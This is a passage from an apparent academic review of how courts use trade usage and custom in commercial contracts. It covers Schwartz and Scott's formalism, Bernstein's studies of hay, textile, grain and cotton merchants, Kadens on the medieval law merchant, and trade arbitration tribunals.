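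The argument also weakens when a slight misreading causes a large loss. Under the Code, a buyer can generally reject goods that fall short of the contract in any respect, so a seller may have to renegotiate from a weak position if a judge sets the required quality slightly too high. If the judge sets it too low, the seller gains nothing beyond the price. Schwartz and Scott write the seller's expected payoff as βk + (1 − β)(⅔k + ⅓r), where k is the contract price, r is what the seller gets after renegotiating, and β is the chance that the court finds the right answer with certainty. Otherwise the court is equally likely to set the quality correctly, too low or too high.

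With a price of $100, a renegotiated payment of $70 and a β of 0.4, the seller expects $94. Evidence that raised β to 0.7 would increase this to $97, so it would be worth having if it cost less than $3. Schwartz and Scott think that trials usually cost too much for such evidence to be worthwhile, except where the product is highly specialised or a piece of evidence, such as a clear custom, is very informative. Firms can also avoid the problem with a warranty that requires the seller to repair or replace faulty goods but removes the buyer's right to reject them.

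All of this depends on courts being right on average, which they cannot be if they read contracts in the wrong language. Schwartz and Scott give the example of a judge who wrongly believes that "red" meant "green" in the parties' trade, and so searches for the correct shade of green. They use it against private-language claims, but a judge can also make the reverse mistake by giving "commercial quality" steel its dictionary meaning when the parties used the trade meaning. Their argument from average accuracy is therefore sound only where most contracts use ordinary language, or where merchants notice their trade terms and identify them for the court.

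### The effect on new kinds of terms

Custom reflects what firms did before, so it may be a poor guide to a contract that tries something new. Bernstein describes a clause that slightly alters a familiar term. If one party proves the usage behind the old term, a court is likely to interpret the new clause as closer to the old practice than its wording suggests. Small improvements are most at risk because their wording differs least from what they replace. The problem is even worse in joint development projects, where the partners may be deliberately abandoning industry conventions.

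Schwartz and Scott add that expensive trials can discourage complex contracts. In their example, a complex contract produces a surplus of $15 and costs $5 to write, for a net gain of $10. A simple one produces $8 and costs $1, for a net gain of $7. The complex contract has a 30% chance of leading to a dispute, and the simple one has none. If a full trial costs $12, the expected gain from the complex contract falls to $6.40 and the parties choose the simple one. If formalist reading lets a judge decide the case without a trial, for $6, the expected gain is $8.20 and they choose the complex one. The result depends on the invented figures and on the assumption that disputes are equally likely under both methods of interpretation.

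Llewellyn had hoped for an offsetting benefit, that as courts identified customs, each industry would acquire a set of standard terms that later parties could rely on. Scott's *Rethinking The Uniformity Norm In Commercial Law* concludes that the Code has produced very few such terms. It finds that in areas outside the Code, such as commercial services, standard terms have developed more successfully and express terms have been interpreted more predictably. Bernstein likewise found that courts rarely mention a usage established in an earlier case. This weakens the older worry that court decisions freeze customs in place, but it also means that most parties have to prove the same customs again.

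### Formalist reading as the default

Schwartz and Scott propose formalist reading only as the default for contracts between firms, which would remain free to ask for context. Firms could do so with a single sentence instructing the court to read their agreement "in light of the customs of the widget trade". They would not have to describe the customs, so they would avoid much of the drafting cost that worries Kraus and Walt.

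Parties could also ask courts to consider context for only some terms. In Schwartz and Scott's example, builders call a piece of wood a "two-by-four" although it measures 1⅝ by 3⅜ inches. Parties to a construction contract could ask the court to read all measurements according to industry custom, but the price and delivery date as ordinary English. Under the present Code, parties who want that division have to identify the ordinary terms and exclude industry custom from each.

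The proposal would change little for many contracts outside the Code. Schwartz and Scott cite a 2009 survey that classified thirty-eight states as formalist and nine as contextual in their general contract law. Schwartz and Sepe (2024) confirm that states still differ in how much evidence of commercial context their courts admit. Sales of goods are the main exception, because the Code's contextual approach governs them even in states that otherwise favour the written words.

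The proposal works best for firms that know when they are using trade language. Merchants who don't know this, or who have never heard of the default, will not think to add a sentence about custom, so they would bear more of the risk of misreading than they do now. Bernstein would limit the change to contracts between businesses, and sees the strongest case for it among larger businesses with legal advice.

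If legislatures will not rewrite the Code, she suggests, courts could at least give full effect to clauses excluding trade usage and more readily find that a usage conflicts with an express term. Firms could then opt out of the contextual system more easily. She thinks researchers will be able to measure which method most firms prefer only after firms have spent years under a default they can easily reject.

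## Views that accept trade usage only in part

Gillette observes that few scholars think courts should consult trade usage in every case or in none. Choosing which usages to accept requires some idea of what a custom is. Kraus and Walt, and Bernstein, mostly argue about how accurately courts find customs, whereas Craswell (2000), in *Do Trade Customs Exist?*, asks in what sense such customs exist.

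### Custom as a pattern that someone has to interpret

Craswell, a law professor at Stanford, treats a custom as a pattern in what merchants have done, much as a legal doctrine is a pattern in what courts have decided. Legal philosophers disagree about whether such patterns exist apart from the person who describes them. Past decisions often fit several rules, and a lawyer who picks one relies on a view about what the decisions were meant to achieve. Craswell argues that customs raise the same problem, so the "goals, beliefs, and other normative premises" of whoever identifies a custom inevitably affect how that person applies it.

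In the Oahu paving case, for example, suppliers had protected pavers from price increases in 1969, 1970 and 1971. That record fits a rule that suppliers hold the old price for every job already bid, under which Nanakuli wins. It also fits a rule that they do so only in ordinary market conditions, under which Shell could argue that the oil embargo released it. The earlier transactions cannot show which rule the suppliers were following, because none took place after an embargo.

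Kraus and Walt summarise Craswell as arguing that trade practices may not exist because they depend so heavily on context. A milder version of this claim is that experienced merchants may share a skill in judging cases instead of a rule they could state. They might agree at once that a particular shipment was acceptable, yet be unable to say in advance what would make the next one acceptable.

An expert witness who says that suppliers held their prices in 1970 is reporting a fact, which the other side can check against invoices. If the witness adds that the custom extends to an embargo, that is a judgment about what a reasonable supplier would do. Invoices cannot refute it, and a paver and an oil company manager who agree about every past sale could still honestly disagree about what those sales committed suppliers to do.

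The Code requires parties to prove usages "as facts", usually to jurors who have never worked in the trade. If custom is largely a skill, Llewellyn's plan to have merchants decide such questions looks more sensible, since lay jurors lack that skill and must rely on witnesses the parties have chosen. Lawyers could also test an expert by asking how he would decide several similar cases, and whether others in the trade would agree.

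The judge's own beliefs also matter. McGowan (2002), in *Recognizing Usages of Trade*, applies Craswell's point to shrink-wrap terms, which are software licence terms that a buyer receives only after ordering and often after paying. In *Step-Saver* (1991), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to treat such terms as part of a contract between a software vendor and a reseller, although the parties' earlier dealings substantially supported the vendor's claim. In *Mortenson* (2000), Washington State's supreme court accepted such terms on what McGowan considers a much weaker record. Between the two decisions, Judge Frank Easterbrook compared buying software on shrink-wrap terms to familiar purchases such as insurance and consumer electronics.

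McGowan suspects that judges accepted the practice partly because they had grown used to it, but he doesn't claim to have proved this. The cases also differed in other ways, since the vendor in *Step-Saver*, for example, had tried and failed to get the reseller to agree to the terms in negotiation.

McGowan thinks judges should make their value judgments openly. Suppose every seller includes a certain term and every buyer ignores it, believing that no court would enforce it. The practice is regular, but a judge can't decide from that alone whether to honour the sellers' wishes or the buyers' belief. McGowan proposes asking whether the gains from the practice exceed the losses, so that those who benefit could in principle compensate those who lose. He admits that this test is easy to pass, because almost any term that cuts a seller's costs might also lower prices for buyers.

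### The reply that ordinary words are no clearer

Kraus and Walt agree with Craswell that few commercial practices are bright-line rules, and that consulting usage would be almost useless if it required such rules. But they point out that ordinary words have the same defect. People can give a few clear examples of what a word covers, but they can decide harder cases only in a particular context, and even then reasonable people may disagree, so a court reading plain English also has to interpret.

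An imprecise custom can still decide some cases. Even if hay merchants disagree about whether a "carload" is ten tons or twelve, they may all agree that eight is too few. A disagreement in court also does not prove that a trade has no custom, because parties to a lawsuit have an incentive to disagree even when their trade does not. Kraus and Walt criticise a court that found no usage for the word "prompt" because one party said it meant the first available ship and the other said thirty days.

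The reply is stronger against the claim that customs do not exist than against the worry about courts. A judge who speaks English can already apply an ordinary word to an unforeseen case, but has probably never graded hay and must learn from witnesses what a hay merchant would see at once. Ordinary meaning and trade meaning both depend on context, but the court starts with far more of the context for ordinary meaning. Kraus and Walt's proposal for merchant juries would narrow that gap.

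Legal theorists have also questioned whether to look for custom in regular conduct. Postema (2012), in *Custom, Normative Practice, and the Law*, rejects the traditional view that a binding custom consists of conduct plus a belief that it is obligatory. He thinks customs arise where people fit their conduct into a shared body of reasons and arguments. If so, the arguments that Oahu's pavers and suppliers made to each other about price protection could be better evidence of custom than how often suppliers granted it.

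Researchers could test Craswell's doubt in a given trade by asking merchants, separately, to decide the same hypothetical disputes and to state the rule they used. If the merchants reached the same decisions and their stated rules predicted those decisions, the trade would have a custom that a witness could report. If they agreed but their rules predicted the decisions poorly, they would share a skill that merchant judges could use more easily than lay jurors. If they disagreed on most decisions, a court would have little custom to enforce, which would count against Kraus and Walt.

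### Gillette's conditions for an enforceable usage

Gillette leaves aside the nature of custom and asks which usages a court can handle. He begins with the trade itself and lists six features that help a usage develop and spread. A trade does not need all of them, but useful customs become more likely as it has more:

- The people affected have similar interests, which is more common in small or local groups.
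- Someone with authority, such as a trade association or a legislature, states the rule and publicises it.
- Traders deal repeatedly, either with the same partners or within a group where news of bad conduct travels.
- They can see whether others comply.
- Newcomers can learn the practice, for instance from association rules, newsletters or conventions.
- Anyone who breaks it suffers for it, through lost business, expulsion or a court judgment.

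A court must also be able to verify the usage, and Gillette describes several mistakes it can make. It may get the content of a usage wrong, such as how many impurities a certain grade of hay may contain. It may miss the limits of a usage, for example by applying a peacetime practice in wartime, or it may treat a favour as a duty. Such mistakes are less likely when the usage depends on whether a particular event happened. For example, a judge needs little knowledge of shipping to apply a rule that the buyer bears the risk once the goods pass the ship's rail.

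The rule on confirmation letters passes this test. In one case, a German buyer sent an Italian seller of windows and doors a letter confirming a discount, and the seller did not object. In 2001 a German court gave the buyer the discount, holding that, by trade usage, a business that receives such a letter must object if it does not want to be bound.

Buyers and sellers share an interest in having a rule about which document contains their contract, even if they care little which rule it is. Both parties, and a judge who knows nothing about the window trade, can tell whether a letter arrived and whether the recipient answered. The court allowed exceptions, such as for a sender who deliberately misdescribed the negotiations, but judges assess that kind of honesty in many contract cases.

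Under these views, a court can still be wrong about whether a usage exists. In 1992 a court in Basel held that a confirmation bound the parties to a sale of fibre between an Austrian seller and a Swiss buyer, because the domestic law of both countries allowed contracts to be formed that way. The legal scholar Peter Schlechtriem objected that Austrian law had changed, and that two matching national practices do not amount to an international usage. Gillette classes such mistakes as errors of law, separate from the difficulty of detecting a custom, but they harm the losing party just as much.

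The customary time for reporting defects is much harder to verify. Under the United Nations sales convention, a buyer must tell the seller about defective goods within a "reasonable time". Anyone can check the date of the complaint, but a judge needs to know the trade to decide how long is reasonable for fish or for machinery. Buyers and sellers also have opposing interests, since a shorter period protects the seller.

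In 1997 a court in Lucerne noted that German authors tended to allow eight days to give notice for durable goods, whereas American law might accept notice after several months. The court settled on one month without identifying what any trade did. Gillette thinks it chose a month to accommodate the different legal systems, not because that period suited the goods. He would still rather have judges consult a trade's practice on such questions than rely on their own sense of what is reasonable. A trade association could make this much easier by publishing a fixed number of days.

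The International Chamber of Commerce already does something similar for delivery. Its Incoterms define common trade terms, specifying who arranges transport and insurance and when the risk of loss passes to the buyer. The Chamber represents both buyers and sellers, explains the terms in detail and revises them often, which reduces the danger of one-sided or outdated rules. But it keeps no record of who complies, and many international traders deal with each other too rarely to fear for their reputations, so courts have to enforce the terms.

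Many of the usage decisions that Gillette examined concern Incoterms, so they are weak evidence that courts can handle unwritten custom. He also cannot say why the remaining cases were mostly easy. Judges may have recognised the limits of their expertise, litigants may have avoided usages that were expensive to prove, or perhaps only simple practices become international. Only the first explanation gives much reason to trust judges with harder usages. His conclusion would be weakened if a wider sample of decisions showed courts often accepting disputed customs about quality, or enforcing practices that merchants had meant as favours.

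By Gillette's conditions, close-knit trades are among the most likely to develop clear customs, but they also have the least need for courts to enforce them, because a trader who ignores a custom soon loses business. Gillette uses this to explain why expert merchant tribunals, which could easily apply custom, might still keep to a contract's written terms. Members can leave customary duties to reputation and use the tribunal for quick, inexpensive decisions. He infers that formalist reading may work less well for traders who are less closely connected, since they cannot rely on gossip to enforce what they left unwritten.

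### How far businesses rely on shared expectations

Stewart Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin who had studied how businesses use contracts since the early 1960s, responded to Bernstein in 2000 with *Relational Contracts Floating on a Sea of Custom?*. According to McGowan, the article endorses Craswell's view of custom "in all but extreme cases". In *A New Legal Realism* (2017), Macaulay argues that much of the American economy depends on the norms and sanctions of long-term relationships.

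Macaulay agrees with Bernstein that firms follow many norms that would make poor legal rules. He quotes the legal scholar Samuel Gross, who wrote that norms of trust and civility may work well in practice but be too vague, complicated, changeable or personal for a legislature to turn into law. But Macaulay's account gives less support to the idea that the written terms are the bargain firms really want. In most transactions, he says, a seller who quotes a fixed price accepts only a "zone of risk". When a supplier's difficulties fall outside that zone, buyers often go to great lengths to help. He acknowledges that some businesses treat a deal strictly as a deal, but considers that world "a very limited one".

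Firms can also reach settlements that are more flexible than anything a court would order. In October 2007 the airline SAS grounded its 27 Bombardier Q400 aircraft after three landing-gear accidents in less than two months. By the following March, Bombardier had agreed to more than $163 million in compensation, and SAS had placed a new order for 27 aircraft worth $883 million. The companies had used future business to settle a past loss. Macaulay does not assume that such settlements are always good, since their results vary.

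American courts that enforce a contract as written also rarely order the seller to deliver. They usually award the buyer the difference between the contract price and the cost of buying elsewhere, and sellers' standard forms often reduce that liability further. Macaulay thinks the small chance of a very large award still encourages firms to perform, and so supports their informal norms. A court could pose that threat under either a formalist or a contextual reading, so his account does not settle which method is better.

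A shared expectation may not be enough to decide a lawsuit. Shell and Nanakuli could have agreed that suppliers should absorb ordinary price increases but disagreed about whether the increase after the embargo was ordinary. Macaulay's zone of risk helps explain why suppliers protected pavers in earlier years, but a jury can't use it to determine where the zone ended in 1974.

It would count against Macaulay if records showed that firms in long relationships routinely insisted on the written price after costs changed sharply. Evidence that they regularly shared the loss would support him, but it would damage Bernstein's position only if those firms also wanted courts to make them share it. One critic, Matthew Braham, called Macaulay's 1963 study badly flawed and asked for a comparison of disputes resolved with and without contract law. Macaulay replied that he would be delighted to see one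 but could not imagine how anyone would produce it. Few firms keep the counts it would require, and it is unclear whether quoting a clause during a negotiation counts as using the law. A car company's lawyer had figures on how often the company had sued and been sued, but refused to reveal them. Later studies in several countries reached conclusions similar to Macaulay's, but he concedes that they too rest largely on businesspeople's opinions.

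## Do trades have uniform customs?

Around the start of the twentieth century, merchants in several American trades tried to write down their customs and found that they disagreed about what the customs were. Bernstein (1999) studied their debates in *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy*, which covers the hay, grain and feed, textile and silk trades. In a draft that Kraus and Walt quote, she concluded that trade-wide usages were "a legal fiction rather than a merchant reality".

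She chose trades in which custom should have thrived. People are most likely to develop and keep shared practices when they repeatedly make similar deals with each other over many years, and the four trades roughly fitted that description in the early twentieth century. Each also ran its own arbitration system, and its association wanted written rules for the arbitrators to apply. A committee could have written the customs down quickly if members had all known the same ones, but in most of the trades it took years.

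Studying trades that wrote rules could bias the result toward finding disagreement, since merchants who already agree have less need for written rules. But Bernstein and her critics both accept that merchants may have good reasons to codify even a clear custom. A trade's decision to write rules is therefore weak evidence of whether its customs were uniform, and the useful evidence is what members said while writing them.

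### Disputes over hay

In 1893, before hay dealers had a national association, about fifty of them met in Syracuse, New York, and judged the quality of bales that shippers had brought. Their opinions differed widely, mainly because they had never had a chance to confer. According to the National Hay Association's *About NHA*, later meetings drew members from New England to Michigan, and an organiser named Willie Bullock then visited several cities to find support for a national body.

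Members of the new association could not agree on what a bale of hay was. One said that a large bale in New York and New England was different from a large bale in the western states, and that Chicago had no clear definition of a small one. Some members defined a bale by size and others by weight. They also disagreed about whether a "carload" meant ten tons or twelve. One speaker predicted that if someone laid out twenty bales in the room, fewer than five of the men present would agree on which should be graded No. 1.

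The association also considered a deadline for requesting certain freight charges. When one member suggested a "reasonable time", others ridiculed the idea. "You might as well leave it out," one said. Their alternatives included fifteen days, nine months, and ten days after payment of the freight bills. As Bernstein notes, judges applying the Code are supposed to look to usage to decide what a reasonable time is, so merchants would need to have some common idea of it. But these members were proposing a rule for the future. A dealer who wanted nine months may have known that most people asked within two weeks. The exchange is better evidence that hay dealers distrusted the phrase than that they had no usual practice.

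Members may also have argued for whichever definition suited their own business. Bernstein thought this explanation unlikely. It fits some of the remarks poorly, since a dealer had little to gain by telling a convention that Chicago lacked a clear definition of a small bale.

### The textile merchants of lower Manhattan

The hay trade covered a continent, so regional differences are unsurprising. The textile trade had centred on a three-block area of lower Manhattan for over thirty years when its merchants began to write their rules, but they still could not agree on what everyday terms such as "first quality" and "second quality" meant.

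They eventually wrote different sets of rules for many small branches of the trade. Even then, they left out many terms and practices because they could not agree on them. The 39-page Worth Street rules took eighteen years to write. Disputes over key terms, including some that the rules defined, did not begin to die down for another twenty years.

Bernstein reports similar difficulties in the grain, silk, cotton and lumber trades. She found some shared usages, such as that hay should not smell bad, but they were either vague or very local.

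Business groups raised the same problem when New York was considering the Code. In a memorandum published in 1954, a merchants' association opposed making "reasonable commercial standards" part of the duty of good faith. It argued that business customs were "far from being uniform" and that it would be hard to decide whether a merchant had met the standard. The association was lobbying against the provision, so its statement is weaker evidence than the debates in which merchants tried and failed to define their own terms.

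### How committees made the rules

The finished trade rules are a poor record of merchants' earlier practices. Bernstein compares the drafting process to legislation and says members' claims about existing usage were one of dozens of considerations. A committee could choose between competing practices or adopt a rule it thought better than any of them. Kraus and Walt agree that the purpose was to replace differing local customs with a single rule. If half a trade measured bales by size and half by weight, a rule requiring measurement by weight would change how half the trade measured them.

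Trade associations still revise their rules by decision. The National Grain and Feed Association's *October 2025 Grain Rules* (2025) list thirteen amendments between 2009 and 2024, all dated in March. Changes in habit do not usually follow such a schedule. The rules govern trades between the association's active members unless the parties specifically agree otherwise, so an amended rule can apply to a member before anyone has made a practice of following it.

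A judge who treats a trade code as proof of usage may therefore enforce a rule that was new when the association adopted it. Such a rule can become a usage later if enough merchants follow it for long enough. The gradual decline of disputes under the Worth Street rules is consistent with this. If that happened, written rules made the textile trade more uniform, whereas the Code's theory assumes that merchants share a practice before anyone writes it down.

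### The 2x4 board

Defenders of unwritten custom often cite the two-by-four, a board smaller than its name suggests. Macaulay did so in his reply to Bernstein.

Bernstein answers that for a very long time merchants did not agree on what a 2x4 was, though they agreed on what it was not. The size varied between the West and the South, between dry and wet wood, and between lumber at the mill and lumber at the yard. Trade associations from across the country tried to settle on a national size, failed, and asked the federal government to set one, which Bernstein says it did in 1964. The standard 2x4 now measures 1½ by 3½ inches, slightly different from the size that Schwartz and Scott give.

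Even with only the vague understanding, a judge could have ruled against a buyer who rejected a delivery because the boards were narrower than four inches, but it would not have helped the judge choose between a seller who shipped the southern size and a buyer who expected the western one. The uniform meaning that makes the 2x4 a popular example came from a written standard.

### The survey around Amarillo

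Because the association debates are so old, Bernstein also draws on a late-1990s survey of the grain and feed trade in and around Amarillo, Texas. She thinks Amarillo has all the conditions that usage needs to develop.

The merchants agreed that a price adjustment was often the right response when goods did not meet the contract, but they disagreed about how to calculate it. Some said the parties should negotiate the amount, and others said the parties should use a regional or local price list.

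The survey also asked whether merchants expected their trading partners to follow unwritten usages. Seventy-two percent said they did, but none could give an example. After further prompting, 65% gave one. Half of these examples were already in written trade rules, and most of the others were maxims such as "My word is my bond." On these figures, at most about a third of the merchants named a practice from outside the rules, and few of those practices could decide a lawsuit.

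Another survey question was what the letters FOB stood for. They stand for "free on board", a term that usually indicates the point at which the seller stops bearing the cost and risk of delivery.

| Answer | Share of merchants |
|---|---|
| "Fee on board" | 32% |
| "Freight on board" | 22% |
| "Factory on balance" | 2% |
| "Freight on delivery" | 2% |
| Did not know | 6% |
| Various other answers | 34% |

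The figures add up to 98%. "Fee on board" may be a misprint for "free on board", in which case about a third of the merchants gave the standard answer.

These answers are weaker evidence than they seem. A grain dealer can know who pays the freight without knowing what FOB stands for, just as many people use "a.m." correctly without knowing the Latin. Bernstein says that the merchants also disagreed about the term's meaning, but her figures cover only what the letters stand for. A merchant who cannot think of a usage in an interview might still recognise a breach of it in practice, particularly if custom is partly a skill, as some versions of Craswell's argument suggest. The disagreement over price adjustments is stronger evidence, because it concerned the content of a practice that the merchants had described.

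Bernstein does not say in the talk how many merchants took part or how the researchers chose them. An answer from 2% of the group implies at least 40 respondents, since one person would be a larger share of a smaller group. With 50 respondents chosen at random, the 72% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The finding that no merchant named a usage without prompting depends less on the exact sample size.

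Written rules may also explain why the merchants had so few unwritten ones. Under the first rule in the Texas Grain and Feed Association's *Trade Rules*, buyers and sellers are to specify the date, quantity, grade, price, type of inspection, type of weights and applicable trade rules when they make a deal. Merchants who do this leave little for custom to settle. All the trades in the 1999 study had active associations, so the findings may not carry over to trades that have never written rules. The evidence before the court included no comparable rulebook for the Oahu paving market, and several witnesses could describe price protection in some detail.

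### Clear customs within a locality

Kraus and Walt think that critics who doubt that trade customs exist need evidence to overcome a strong presumption, because merchants of all kinds insist that fairly clear norms govern their conduct. The Amarillo survey weakens this presumption, because most merchants there also insisted that such norms existed but could not say what they were.

Their reply to the association records is more persuasive. They argue that the records show at most that the trades lacked uniform national customs, and that the records contain good evidence of clear local ones. One member of the hay association said that No. 1 timothy, a grass grown for hay, in one producing area might be No. 2 in another, and a different grade again where the buyer received it. This suggests that each area had its own understanding of the grade. The early history of the trade is consistent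 with this, since the first hay grades were local and only a few men in a single market used them.

The Code does not require a national custom. Its Official Comments refer to what words would mean to people "in a given locality or in a given vocation or trade". Bernstein accepted that local customs existed, although she expressed some doubt about them in a footnote.

But the evidence for clear local customs is also thin. Speakers at a national convention were mostly comparing regions, so their remarks do not establish that dealers within a region agreed. Evidence from a single place often suggests that there was no clear local custom. Chicago had no clear definition of a small bale, the textile merchants of lower Manhattan argued for eighteen years, and the merchants around Amarillo calculated price adjustments in different ways.

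Local customs also help courts little with sales between regions. Suppose a dealer in Michigan sells No. 1 timothy hay to a buyer in New York, and ships hay that counts as No. 1 in Michigan but only No. 2 in New York. Each party is right by its own local custom, and a judge can't tell from either custom which should apply. Kraus and Walt accept that usage would have been useless for contracts between merchants whose local customs conflicted. These contracts may most need a court's help, since two dealers in the same town are more likely to understand each other's terms.

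According to Gillette, defenders of incorporation say that Bernstein has at most identified conditions under which incorporation is an inferior strategy. Sales between regions with conflicting customs are one such condition. How much this concession matters depends on what share of sales are between such regions, and we can't determine that from the association records or the Amarillo survey.

### Imprecise and outdated customs

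Kraus and Walt point out that custom could still rule out an eight-ton carload of hay, but they acknowledge that it could not settle a dispute over a delivery of ten tons. On a contract for 50 carloads, the two definitions differ by 100 tons. Under the "minimum variation" comment that the Ninth Circuit used in *Nanakuli*, the buyer might be entitled to ten tons a carload. Courts could apply that rule, but it would favour the seller in every such case, including those where both parties had meant twelve tons.

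Disputes that reach court are also likely to fall within the uncertain range. A seller who delivered eight tons could cite no custom and would have good reason to settle, but a seller who delivered ten could find witnesses to say that ten was normal. An imprecise custom may therefore be more useful for preventing lawsuits than for deciding them.

Kraus and Walt also object that evidence from around 1900 is of little use for judging trade today. American markets were then only starting to grow from local to national. They suspect that the economy had outgrown its customs, and that associations wrote rules because they could not wait for a national practice to develop as local ones had. If so, merchants' efforts to write rules are a sign of how much they depended on custom.

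This explanation fits hay better than textiles, because the textile merchants had worked within a few streets of each other for three decades. The Amarillo survey partly answers the objection about age, although it too is now more than 25 years old. Changes since then could have made customs more or less uniform. Faster communication helps a practice spread, but it also lets firms buy from distant sellers who have never heard of the practice. Trade associations have also kept adding to their rules, which can make a trade more uniform while reducing the role of unwritten custom.

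### Medieval merchants

Many legal scholars trust merchant custom because of the medieval "law merchant", or *lex mercatoria*. In the usual account, merchants who travelled between European fairs developed this unwritten law, which was the same everywhere, and applied it in their own courts without help from rulers. According to Bernstein, people around the world cite it as proof that unwritten trade usages exist.

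In *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015), the legal historian Emily Kadens tested this story against the records of medieval trade and rejected it. She explains that the known uses of the phrase begin in late thirteenth-century England, where it referred mainly to procedure. Some courts heard commercial disputes faster than ordinary courts and under more flexible rules of evidence, and both local people and travelling merchants could use them. The surviving rolls of English fair courts record only a few occasions when a court asked merchants about a rule of commercial practice, such as whether an agent could sue in place of the person he represented. Many supposed merchant rules varied even within England.

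In a 1303 charter, Edward I ordered his officers to do speedy justice according to the law merchant, but to investigate contract disputes by the customs of the fair or town where the parties had made their contract. Such local custom is close to the kind that Kraus and Walt defend. The charter also specified which locality's custom to apply, which would have helped the hay dealers.

The story's dates are also doubtful. Its supporters place the origins of the law merchant anywhere from the tenth century to the twelfth, but before about 1150 most traders were farmers, artisans, fishermen or representatives of monasteries who sold their surplus. Those who brought foreign goods sold them mostly to consumers. These traders had little use for a body of rules about sales between merchants.

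Kadens attributes the idea of a universal law merchant largely to English polemicists of the seventeenth century. Lawyers were then arguing over which courts should hear commercial cases, and the claim that merchants everywhere shared one law helped those who wanted to keep such cases out of the common law courts. Gerard Malynes made that claim in a popular commercial manual of 1622, and later lawyers and historians accepted it. But he wrote little about the sale of goods beyond a page on a cloth contract and some scattered remarks. Kadens has found no medieval or early modern manual, in any of six languages, that sets out customary sales rules for long-distance traders.

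Merchants could manage without uniform rules because local governments protected their legal rights and brokers helped them with unfamiliar local customs. In *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, Kadens (2004) argued that merchant customs might have failed to regulate trade without public authority behind them.

Kadens also doubts that custom can easily be made to resemble enacted law. An abstract of her work posted on Legal History Blog (2016) describes custom in its natural state as "fluid, uncertain, equitable, and communitarian". She argues that jurists have tried to make it resemble enacted law for nearly 900 years, without success. This makes the textile merchants' eighteen years of argument less surprising. They were trying to turn flexible practices into fixed definitions, and may have had to settle questions that their practices had always left open.

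Recent research supports her main conclusion. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, reports that archival research has so far produced "virtually no evidence of universal customary law". Dyble also corrects a common view of Levin Goldschmidt, the German lawyer whose remarks on "immanent law" Llewellyn admired. English-speaking scholars, influenced by Whitman, have often portrayed him as a romantic believer in folk custom, but his 1891 history of commercial law devotes about four pages to Germanic influences, 39 to Roman jurisprudence and at least 58 to the law of medieval Italy. He also warned against exaggerating how universal medieval commercial law had been. Llewellyn seems to have drawn on a much earlier book, from 1857, so the correction bears more on Goldschmidt's views than on Llewellyn's.

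The law merchant still has defenders, though some of them don't address whether its customs were uniform. *One More Time With Feeling*, by Leeson, disputes the charge that the law merchant is a myth, but focuses on its role in modern international disputes. A well-known 1990 article by Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast uses the law merchant as its main example. Almendares (2025) explains in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* that the article starts from situations in which effective enforcement does not exist. Merchants could have found ways to enforce their bargains even if the rules differed from town to town.

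Kadens allows that some merchant practices may have spread widely. Judging by what Malynes covered at length, they concerned bills and notes, insurance, banking, shipping, guarantees and agency. A merchant who accepts a bill of exchange in Bruges needs someone in Florence to honour it, so traders in both cities have a strong reason to treat the document the same way. Cloth merchants have less reason to agree on what counts as good quality, because a buyer can inspect the cloth before paying. Article 2 mostly deals with questions of the second sort, such as whether hay is No. 1 or how much makes a carload.

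## How grain, cotton and diamond merchants judge their own disputes

Bernstein studied the tribunals of three trades and found that grain and cotton arbitrators put written rules first, while diamond arbitrators did not. A merchant sitting as an arbitrator usually knows the trade's customs already, whereas a judge has to learn them from witnesses. If merchant arbitrators decide disputes by custom, the only problem with the Code may be that it relies on outsiders to find that custom. But merchants must have some other reason to prefer written rules if their arbitrators know the custom and still set it aside.

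### Grain and feed

The National Grain and Feed Association represents firms that buy and sell grain and animal feed for actual delivery. It began arbitrating members' disputes in 1896 and has published written decisions since 1902, which gave Bernstein a long record for her 1996 study. Members must bring disputes with each other to the association, where industry arbitrators decide them. If a member refuses to take part or does not pay an award, the association can report this in its newsletter and suspend or expel the firm.

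Members usually agree on a sale by telephone, sometimes through a broker, and then exchange written confirmations. In a dispute, the arbitrators look first at the contract and then at the association's trade rules. They turn to trade usage only if neither covers the issue, and they do not let it alter either one. They are equally reluctant to rely on how the firms behaved under earlier contracts or the present one.

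The trade rules leave few gaps for usage to fill. They cover contract formation, performance, breach, damages and excuses for non-performance, with separate rules for barge shipments and barge hire. A dealer who agrees only the grade, quantity, price and shipping period by telephone therefore still has a detailed contract. Firms may replace any trade rule with their own term, but members cannot contract out of the arbitration procedure.

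Some of the rules still rely on general standards, such as "due diligence". A court applying that standard would probably ask what diligence merchants in the trade normally show. The arbitrators in a 1992 dispute between Guthrie Corporation and Continental Grain knew the trade well enough to answer that themselves, but they suggested that the association's rules committee consider a more specific definition to prevent similar disputes. A panel in 1993 also told the committee about a problem with the wording of a barge rule.

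*The NGFA Arbitration System at Work* (Bernstein, 2007) is a second, favourable description of the system, which the association hosts on its website. By then the association was posting its rules and decisions publicly online and running seminars on them. It charged a firm $1,600 to file a claim for $160,000, compared with $4,000 at the American Arbitration Association, the best-known general provider. The association's 2025 Grain Rules show that the basic arrangement has lasted.

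### The cotton tribunals

Cotton merchants buy from growers and sell to textile mills. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, Bernstein (2001) drew on the trade's rules and arbitration files, and on interviews and surveys from the 1990s. She found that the trade had almost entirely left the public legal system.

Two tribunals heard the most important disputes. The Board of Appeals heard disputes between merchants and mills. The merchants' association appointed one arbitrator and the mills' association the other, and they decided cases from documents alone, with the firms' names removed. They could call in a third arbitrator if they disagreed, but in 28 cases between 1975 and 1996 they never needed to. The Memphis Cotton Exchange, whose 90 or so member firms handled about three-quarters of the American cotton trade, mainly heard disputes between merchants. Its seven arbitrators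 held hearings with witnesses and cross-examination. From 1978 to 1991 its cases took 39 days on average, and the longest took 84.

Both tribunals applied rules that avoided general standards. The word "reasonable" appeared once in the Southern Mill Rules, which governed most sales to mills, and twice in the Memphis rules. A mill had ten business days after the last of a shipment arrived to complain about the cotton's quality. The Southern Mill Rules also defined terms such as "raingrown", "long staple" and "prompt", which at least one court could not define.

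Cotton quality was harder to reduce to rules. A description of a single lot could involve more than forty features besides its grade, and experts often disagreed about the same sample. The merchants' and mills' associations therefore had a separate board for quality disputes, and in 1972 that board arranged for government cotton examiners in Memphis to do the work. Custom kept a formal role in these disputes, because the quality board's own rules called for "the general interpretation of the trade" if the contract and the rules left a point open.

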